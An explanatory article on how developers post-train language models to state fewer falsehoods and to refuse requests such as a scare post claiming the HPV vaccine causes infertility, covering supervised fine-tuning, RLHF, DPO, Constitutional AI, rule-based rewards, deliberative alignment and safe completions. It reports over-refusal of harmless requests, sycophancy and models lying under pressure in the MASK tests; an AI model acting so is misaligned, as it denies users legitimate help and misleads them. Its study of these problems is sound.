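# Training language models to avoid misinformation and refuse malicious requests

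## What the training is meant to change

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers build a model in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. All later training is post-training, in which developers shape how the model responds to users. Their goals include getting the model to state fewer falsehoods and to decline requests meant to cause harm, including requests to write disinformation.

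Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Readers often can't tell from the text alone whether it was meant to deceive, since a worried parent and a paid propagandist may post the same sentence.

The example here is the false claim that vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, makes people infertile. Henschke, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, reviewed 225 studies and found no association between the vaccine and infertility. They rated the certainty of that finding as moderate. It rests on two studies, one following 3,483 women and 1,022 men and the other surveying 1,114 women. An accurate answer is therefore that the vaccine probably does not cause infertility. Calling this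 proved beyond doubt would overstate the evidence.

The evidence for the similar claim about COVID-19 vaccines is mixed. Nordvall, Schön and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *COVID-19 vaccination carries no association with childbirth rates in Sweden*. But *Associations between inactivated COVID-19 vaccination status and timing and fertility*, a study of women having embryos transferred during fertility treatment, reports that vaccination may lower the chance of a live birth by 11%. A developer who wants a model to treat "vaccines harm fertility" as false has to specify which vaccine and which patients.

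### Why a base model repeats falsehoods

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This procedure rewards likely text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that people write them more often than false ones. On some subjects, people write many false ones. *COVID-19 and the Endocrine System*, a medical review, cites a survey of a Middle Eastern population in which 23.4% of respondents believed that COVID-19 vaccination would cause infertility. Online posts by people who hold such beliefs can enter the training text alongside the rebuttals.

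In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model produces because they are probable in its training text. They wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. When the researchers changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better, so the form of the questions was probably not the cause of their errors.

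The test behind the 58% was deliberately hard, because Lin and colleagues had removed draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-3 erred in everyday use. It is also old. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that larger models no longer did worse and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored close to human level on a two-choice version. Models with post-training also scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for a good part of the gain.

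Some of the falsehoods that language models state do not imitate human ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model hallucinates when it states a plausible falsehood that nobody asked for. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, base models will make some errors of this kind even when their training text contains none.

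Instead of guessing, a model can abstain by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer because the answer is uncertain. TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that reply would get a perfect truthfulness score but be useless. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. The best-performing version of GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the human.

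A base model also has no settled tendency to refuse, because it simply continues documents. In its training text, a request for an article is often followed by the article, so a request for a false article tends to get one as well. This is only loosely "following instructions", since the model may just as easily continue with a second request. Its output depends heavily on the prompt. Lin and colleagues shifted GPT-3's truthfulness considerably by changing only the text placed before each question.

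### Four behaviours that often go under one name

People who complain that chatbots "spread misinformation" may have any of four things in mind, and a good answer looks different in each.

**A model can state a falsehood unprompted.** For example, a user who has expressed no false belief asks for the side effects of the HPV vaccine, and the model includes infertility in the list. A good answer gives only the documented side effects, which do not include infertility. If the user wants a figure that the model has no basis for, such as the infertility rate among vaccinated women in one small town, the model should decline to give one. Recent models do fairly well on plain questions about vaccines. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026), four chatbots answered 90 multiple-choice questions in March 2026, and their scores ranged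 from 86% correct for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini. Accuracy varied somewhat by language in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, where 13 models averaged 86.0% in English and 80.0% in Chinese. Both tests included the right answer among the options, and choosing it is easier than writing an answer without options.

A model can **accept a false premise** in the question it is asked. "How long after the HPV vaccine does infertility set in?" assumes that the vaccine causes infertility, and any answer in months would accept that. A good answer corrects the premise and then addresses the worry behind the question. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from an online medical forum in which a clinician had corrected the patient in this way, and tested five models on 100 of them. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of cases,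 but in 73% it also went along with the question as asked. In one example, a diabetic woman with a red, injured toe asks how to dig out a splinter, and the model warns her about infection and then explains how to do it. Claude Opus 4.5 went along with 33% of the questions even when it was given a list of the patient's mistaken assumptions. Evidently, a model can identify an error and still build on it. Every question in the set needed correcting, so the test doesn't measure how often models wrongly correct patients who are right.

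**Flattering a mistaken belief.** Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes: "I know the HPV vaccine made my sister infertile, and her doctor won't admit it." A sycophantic answer agrees or greatly understates the evidence against the claim. A good answer can be kind about the sister while giving the same account of the evidence that a neutral enquirer would get. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) put eleven vaccine myths to three free chatbots in July 2025, once as a curious sceptic and once as a convinced believer. Two medical raters judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because the myths were short and well known, and each conversation ended after one answer. The researchers all work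 for Pfizer, which makes vaccines.

A model that correctly answers that the HPV vaccine doesn't cause infertility may still, if asked, write a Facebook post warning parents that it does. A good answer declines to present the false claim as true and offers something close to the request, perhaps a post that takes parents' fears seriously and reports what the studies found. Context can change what is appropriate, since a teacher may want a labelled example for a lesson on misinformation, or a novelist may need a character who believes the claim.

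Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. An example would be a model refusing to summarise the review by Henschke and colleagues because the words "vaccine" and "infertility" appeared together. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from state-backed propaganda outlets, along with harmless political posts for comparison. Many of the models that resisted the propaganda best also avoided political posts in general.

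The same model can do well on one of these behaviours and badly on another. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took roughly 13,000 true and false claims and phrased each one in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each of three tested models contradicted when set to reason before answering.

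| How the user puts the false claim | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 78.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Tentative belief | 68.7 | 71.1 | 79.2 |
| Firm belief, asking for evidence | 63.4 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Request for an article | 50.2 | 61.4 | 70.3 |
| Demand for a report | 29.6 | 63.3 | 58.8 |

The claims are the same in every row, so missing knowledge cannot explain the drop. Sathyanathan and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it disagreed with the false claim, so a refusal that did not correct the claim would not count. The figures in the lower rows may therefore understate how often the models declined to write the falsehood.

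### Ability, tendency, truth and honesty

A model's capability is what it could do, and its propensity is what it tends to do under given conditions. The drop in the table reflects a change in propensity. Refusal training, which is post-training that teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful, also aims mainly to change propensity. A model that can explain clearly why the infertility claim is wrong can probably also write a persuasive version of it. Developers want the model to remain able to explain the error but be unwilling to write the scare post.

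Truthfulness also differs from honesty. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states what it believes. A model trained only on anti-vaccine forums might believe that the HPV vaccine causes infertility, and telling a user so would be honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard because outsiders can check whether a statement is true without working out what a machine "believes". They also worry that rewarding honesty alone would give a system a reason to believe convenient falsehoods.

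Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty. They asked each model a factual question several times in a neutral way and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to say otherwise, such as drafting a press statement, and counted a lie whenever its statement contradicted the belief. None of the leading models they reported on was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

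The word "lie" is debatable here because in some of the scenarios the user wants the falsehood and only later readers would be deceived. The test therefore partly measures whether a model will write falsehoods on request. A deeper difficulty is that researchers may have no insight into what a model takes to be true, in which case *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined".

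### Post-training in outline

Post-training commonly has three steps, though developers vary and repeat them.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or select good responses to a wide range of requests and the model learns to reproduce them. The examples might include a short, accurate reply to a question about HPV vaccination and fertility, and a polite refusal to write a scare post on the subject.

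Next, people, or other models following written guidelines, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores an answer by predicting how well it would do in such a comparison.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score highly. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods are called preference training.

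Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that methods of this type reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the score reflects somebody's judgement, which can favour the wrong thing. If the people comparing answers prefer ones that agree with them, training will reward sycophancy. Sambara and colleagues suspect that something similar explains their own results, and that current methods may teach models to avoid the friction of correcting a user.

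These steps use a limited set of examples to adjust the parameters that produce all of the model's text. They don't give it a list of banned claims or a fact-checker. Much therefore depends on generalisation, meaning how the model behaves on requests unlike those in its training. A model trained to refuse to write the HPV post in English may or may not refuse the same post about a measles vaccine, or in Portuguese, or late in a long conversation. Refusals can also generalise too far, so that the model turns away a nurse who wants a leaflet on vaccines and fertility.

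### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Mathematical arguments can show what must be true of any model that meets certain assumptions, such as that some errors are unavoidable, but someone still has to check that real models meet those assumptions. To study cause and effect, researchers train copies of a model that differ in one ingredient and compare the results. These training experiments are expensive, so researchers often use models much smaller than the ones the public uses.

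In studies of model internals, researchers look for the mechanism by recording the numerical activity inside a model as it answers or refuses. They sometimes alter that activity to see whether the behaviour changes. Benchmark tests compare many finished models on a fixed set of requests, but they do little to explain the differences because companies disclose little about how they trained each model. Observing chatbots in use comes closest to what the public encounters, but this evidence is the hardest to interpret because web search, filters and hidden instructions may affect a deployed chatbot's answers as well as its training.

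## Training models to refuse malicious requests

A base model may well write a Facebook post warning parents that the HPV vaccine causes infertility if asked to. Since 2022, developers have published a series of methods for training models to respond differently, and most of the later methods address a fault in an earlier one. Newer models have replaced those described in work from before 2025, but newer methods still use the same basic sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training.

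### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning on example refusals. For the scare post, the example might be "I can't write that, because studies haven't found that the vaccine causes infertility." To make that answer more probable, the training minimises

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t in the example answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the request and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over the whole answer. If the model assigns the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the total. Raising the probability to 0.8 reduces that to about 0.2. Pretraining uses the same calculation, but on an enormous collection of documents instead of a small set of chosen answers.

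Once an answer has begun with "I can't", much of the rest is easy to predict, which is one reason the training may mostly affect the first few tokens. The examples also contain only good answers, so the model gets no direct signal that a scolding refusal is worse than a polite one, or that the scare post is worse than either.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which covered around 13,000 prompts. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A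 ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

From these pairs a reward model learns to give every answer a score, r(x, y). Training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the answer that the contractor preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two answers score 2 points apart, the reward model is in effect predicting an 88% chance that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring one.

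In the last stage the language model answers new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

E is the average over the model's own answers, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the reward. The second, called the KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving away from π₀, and β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, so a model that moves too far from π₀ can earn high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty, the model may also give only a few high-scoring answers, which in refusal training could mean the same apology for every request.

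The value of β can greatly change how often the trained model refuses. Assume that the starting model has only two possible replies to the request, writing the scare post 90% of the time and refusing 10% of the time, and that the reward model gives the post −1 and the refusal 2. The optimal model under this objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The trained model refuses 69% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.5, so it still sometimes writes the post at both settings.

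The objective moves the model towards whatever answers people preferred when comparing them, and includes nothing specific to refusal. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors making these comparisons to put helpfulness to the user first during training, so InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions. When asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues warned that models which follow instructions better may make it easier to produce convincing misinformation.

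A developer who wants refusals therefore has to collect comparisons in which people prefer a refusal to the scare post. The result then depends on those people's judgement, and they often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them labelled each comparison.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is cumbersome because the developer has to train a separate reward model and then have the language model generate new answers throughout reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without either step.

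Rafailov and colleagues started from the rule in the worked case, that the best model multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that rule for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z is very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the request, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the reward model's formula gives the DPO loss:

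−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

The loss can be computed directly from the probabilities that the language model and its frozen copy assign to each answer. For example, y⁺ might be a refusal and y⁻ the scare post. At the start of training the model and the copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then triples the probability of the refusal and cuts that of the post to a third, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.59. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

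"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on controlling the sentiment of text, summarising, and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did as well as RLHF or better. Those models are small by later standards, and the results are little evidence of how well DPO teaches refusal. The method also inherits the weaknesses of its preference pairs. If every pair about vaccines ranks a refusal above a scare post, and none ranks a useful leaflet above a needless refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever vaccines come up.

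### Constitutional AI

Training on human comparisons had already produced that kind of overcaution by 2022. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had trained an assistant on separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and once a user had written something objectionable, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They instead wrote a short list of principles, a "constitution", and had a language model judge harm.

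The method begins with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would probably write the scare post if asked. The researchers then ask the same model to criticise its answer against a principle drawn at random from the list, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. The criticism might be that the post would frighten parents with a false claim, and the rewrite might explain that studies have found no link with infertility. They repeat this cycle to produce four revisions per request. Finally, they use ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a base model on the original requests paired with the model's revised answers, leaving out the criticisms.

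Bai and colleagues used 182,831 requests designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. Bai and colleagues also wrote 16 principles for revising the answers, many of them similar. One is to remove any harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. That principle doesn't mention falsehood, so a model applying it to the scare post would have to recognise the false claim as harmful or dangerous in order to remove it.

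The reinforcement learning stage replaces human judgements of harm with a model's. The fine-tuned assistant writes two answers to each request. The researchers then show another model both answers and a principle, and ask it a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the training label, which might be 80% for one answer and 20% for the other. The researchers combine these labels with human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and continue as in RLHF.

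Crowdworkers judged the finished constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. Bai and colleagues also report that their models were almost never evasive. But the comparison was not quite even, because they told the crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones when both were equally harmless, while the human-feedback model was trained on judgements made under older instructions without that preference. Some of its lower score therefore reflects the change in instructions.

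The study also shows that the written principles controlled the outcome only loosely. Using more principles did not noticeably change harmlessness scores. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions that followed them were generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when they revised their answers without criticizing them first. With too much reinforcement learning, the models became harsh towards users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers.

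### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves a model wide discretion over what counts as harmful. OpenAI wanted closer control over which requests its models refused and how they refused them. Human labelling had caused problems with both. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers that gave users in distress the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries.

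Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour down into yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply" and "uses judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, φᵢ, then enter the reward directly:

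total reward = r(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The first term comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. A fitting procedure, which can run on a laptop in a couple of minutes, looks for weights wᵢ that put a good answer at least 1 point above a worse one.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives the vaccine post 3 and any refusal 1, so the post would win on helpfulness alone. The weights are 2 for refusing, −3 for complying and −1 for judgmental language. If the grader is certain of every statement, the post scores 3 − 3 = 0, a refusal that lectures the user 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, and a polite refusal 1 + 2 = 3.

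Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One was trained without safety data, one with human safety labels, and one with rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and the percentages below come from those ratings.

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) |
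|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The untrained model's 93.6% looks high because 283 of the 353 test requests were harmless. On 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, an automatic grader passed 69% of the untrained model's answers, compared with 96% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 99.8% for the one trained on human labels. Human labels therefore produced the safest model, while rule-based rewards gave the best compromise between safety and needless refusals. Mu and colleagues ranked the models by a score that weighs unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer who considers one scare post worse than several unnecessary refusals might choose differently.

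The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human labels scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless request in the test set. The human comparisons had included too few cases in which a refusal ranked low, so the reward model had never learned that refusing could be wrong. The researchers had to fix the data before they could make the comparison in the table.

They also changed one part of the training method at a time, using a smaller model. Fine-tuning on ideal refusals without the rule-based reward made the model moderately safer, but less so than the full method. Increasing the share of training requests that deserved refusal made the model safer but also increased needless refusals. These controlled comparisons show the effect of each change more clearly than comparisons between finished products do.

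The rules depend on the grader's accuracy, which rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest. They also covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Disinformation would be harder to cover, because judging whether an answer "presents a false health claim as true" requires medical knowledge, whereas a grader can detect an apology from the text alone.

### Deliberative alignment

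In all of these methods, the language model is trained on examples or scores, not on the policy behind them, so it has to infer the policy. If it is trained on refusals to write scare posts about three vaccines, it may learn to refuse requests to deceive people about health, or only requests for posts about vaccines.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on the text of the rules. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness and gives it safety-related prompts, each with the relevant part of the written policy. The model reasons about the policy and then answers. For the scare post, it might reason that the user wants to present a false claim to parents as true, and that the policy forbids this but would allow an accurate post about the same worry.

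OpenAI then filters these examples using a reward model that has access to the policy. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the remaining prompts and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. The model can no longer copy the rules from the prompt, so it has to learn them to reproduce reasoning that cites them. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, again using a reward model with access to the policy. People don't have to write any of the example answers or reasoning.

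OpenAI reported that o1, the first model trained this way, gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 also differed from those models in other ways, including its general reasoning ability, so the comparison cannot show how much the policy training contributed.

Other groups have since built on the idea. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two training sets, SafeChain and STAR-1, that also combine harmful requests with written-out reasoning. It cites an experiment in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety, so long deliberation may not always be what helps. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), stronger reasoning models wrote the examples used to train weaker ones. Larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers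 while writing these examples, so a developer with only a small teacher would start with worse training examples.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's later model o3 had a policy to reason about, but it still had to either comply or refuse, and its choice depended heavily on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that o3 fully answered a risky technical question but refused a more malicious-sounding request for the same information. They call such requests dual-use because the same answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. They proposed judging the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent, and OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-5.

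Safe-completion training keeps the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model to reason about which of three kinds of response to give. If a request is harmless, such as a question about whether the HPV vaccine affects fertility, the model answers it directly and in full. If a full answer would go too far, the model gives a safe completion, which contains only general information. For example, if someone asks how anti-vaccine campaigns persuade parents, it might outline their tactics without writing a ready-made campaign. If the model cannot safely meet even part of a request, it declines, briefly explains why and offers an alternative. Under a policy that forbids health disinformation, the scare post would call for this response.

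The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness, h, and the other for safety, s. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked. It can also be helpful indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative. Safety falls gradually from 1 for an answer that follows the policy to 0 for a serious or definite violation. With assumed scores, three answers to the request for the scare post would compare like this:

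| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the post | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Declines and gives accurate information about the vaccine and fertility | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Refusal training would have treated a bare refusal here as correct. Under the product, a bare refusal receives a sixth of the informative refusal's reward, which encourages the model to be useful even when it refuses. The product also discourages needless refusals. If a nurse asks for an accurate leaflet on vaccines and fertility, a full answer might receive 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a bare refusal only 0.1.

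Training can favour insinuation over refusal if the safety model scores borderline answers too leniently. Suppose the model writes a post that never states that the vaccine causes infertility but says that "many parents are asking questions", and the post's helpfulness score is 0.8. If its safety score is 0.5, its reward is 0.4, which is less than the informative refusal receives. If its safety score is 0.8, its reward is 0.64, which is more than the refusal receives. The formula also has no separate term for truth, so an invented statistic in an informative refusal lowers the reward only if one of the two reward models detects it. Developers therefore also need rewards for factual accuracy.

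OpenAI also changed its rule on illegal activity at the same time. Under the earlier rule, the model's response depended on whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier, so general information is often acceptable. The model still refuses when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

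#### The experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. The only intended difference was that one version learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, which had safe-completion training.

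The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers no direct help but explains the risks scores 2, so a model would gain a point by adding a sentence of safety advice to every refusal.

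On malicious requests for help with illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. A model that tries to give a useful answer to such requests has more chances to say too much. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were probably minor. Their severity ratings are consistent with this, since a smaller share of the safe-completion models' unsafe answers fell in the moderate and high categories. Many additional mild failures would lower that share even if the number of severe failures stayed the same. However, the researchers also plotted severity across all answers, including safe ones, and found a shift from more severe to less severe harm.

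In the production pair, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. The effect of safe-completion training cannot be isolated from this comparison, because GPT-5 also differed from o3 in its architecture, training data and general capability. A more capable model might apply any policy more accurately, including plain refusal. The models in the controlled pair, which did not have these differences, were roughly equally safe on malicious prompts, so at least some of the 10-point gain probably came from something other than safe-completion training.

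The researchers ran a smaller test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe, but the one trained to give safe completions was about half a point more helpful. In the production pair, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The same differences between GPT-5 and o3 complicate that comparison.

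Automatic graders may share the blind spots of the models they grade, so outside reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts. Three to five people judged each pair without knowing which model wrote each answer. They didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment of what was safe.

| Model | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
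| Controlled pair: safe completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Production pair: o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Production pair: GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The helpfulness figures don't add up to 1 because some comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of answers given the lowest of four ratings, clearly unsafe, fell by a third. This comparison is the best evidence for the method because it uses a matched pair and ratings from people who had no access to the policy the models had learned. It supports a large gain in helpfulness and a modest one in safety.

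It is uncertain how far that extends to disinformation. The human reviewers saw only prompts about illegal activity. In the automatic test, illegal activity made up 67% of the prompts, while a single category covering harmful attempts at political influence, leaks of personal data and defamation made up 9.8%. Health misinformation was not a named category. The method works by withholding operational detail, which keeps the dangerous steps out of a general account of a dangerous activity. It may suit disinformation less well, because a short, vague scare post can mislead as well as a detailed one.

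### Published rules and current practice

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, models should follow instructions except in certain categories that "require refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published in March, explains that the rules are divided into hard rules, which no user can override, and defaults. The hard rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, or that would break the law.

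Truthfulness is one of the defaults, which a model should follow unless a user explicitly asks for something else. This lets a novelist have a character who believes that vaccines cause infertility. A model trained on these rules therefore doesn't refuse a request merely because the text would be false. To refuse the scare post, it has to recognise the post as harmful under some other rule. This is harder than recognising a request for a weapon, because the harm depends on whether anyone publishes the post and whether parents believe it.

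OpenAI leaves the exact training recipe out of the Model Spec because its methods may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. Outsiders can therefore read the rules more easily than they can learn how the company currently trains models to follow them. Other developers appear to have moved in a similar direction. According to Yuan and colleagues, the 2025 system card Anthropic released with Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring the more helpful answers among those that comply with its policy.

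The change isn't universal. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) write in *ALTSTEER* that many systems still centre on a choice between complying and refusing. They found that Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024, often answered harmful requests with little more than "I can't answer that." Anyone can download an open model and keep using it, so models with older refusal training remain in use after companies have replaced that training in their own products.

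Publishing the rules allows others to check models against them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's published principles 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation, one of those closest to disinformation. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgmental refusals. Both models are now old. In the main analysis, each company's model also judged its own answers, so a misreading of a rule could go unnoticed.

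OpenAI accepts that its current models don't fully follow the Model Spec and gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, and no set of training examples covers every situation users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and generalise in ways the company did not intend. OpenAI writes that deliberative alignment helps with this but does not fully solve it.

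## Training models to state fewer falsehoods

Refusal training can stop a model from writing a scare post about the HPV vaccine, but it does little to prevent factual errors in answers to honest questions. To reduce those errors, developers use the same kinds of preference training and reinforcement learning, with a score that depends on whether the answer is true.

Producing that score is the hard part. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one short model-written biography, and that checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Training needs thousands of scored answers, so researchers have automated the checking.

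### Ranking answers by checked facts

Tian and colleagues used fact-checking to create preference pairs. They had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". Another model checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia article, and the biography's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. The researchers paired each biography with every other biography of the same person and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. They then trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They repeated the procedure with questions about 150 medical conditions.

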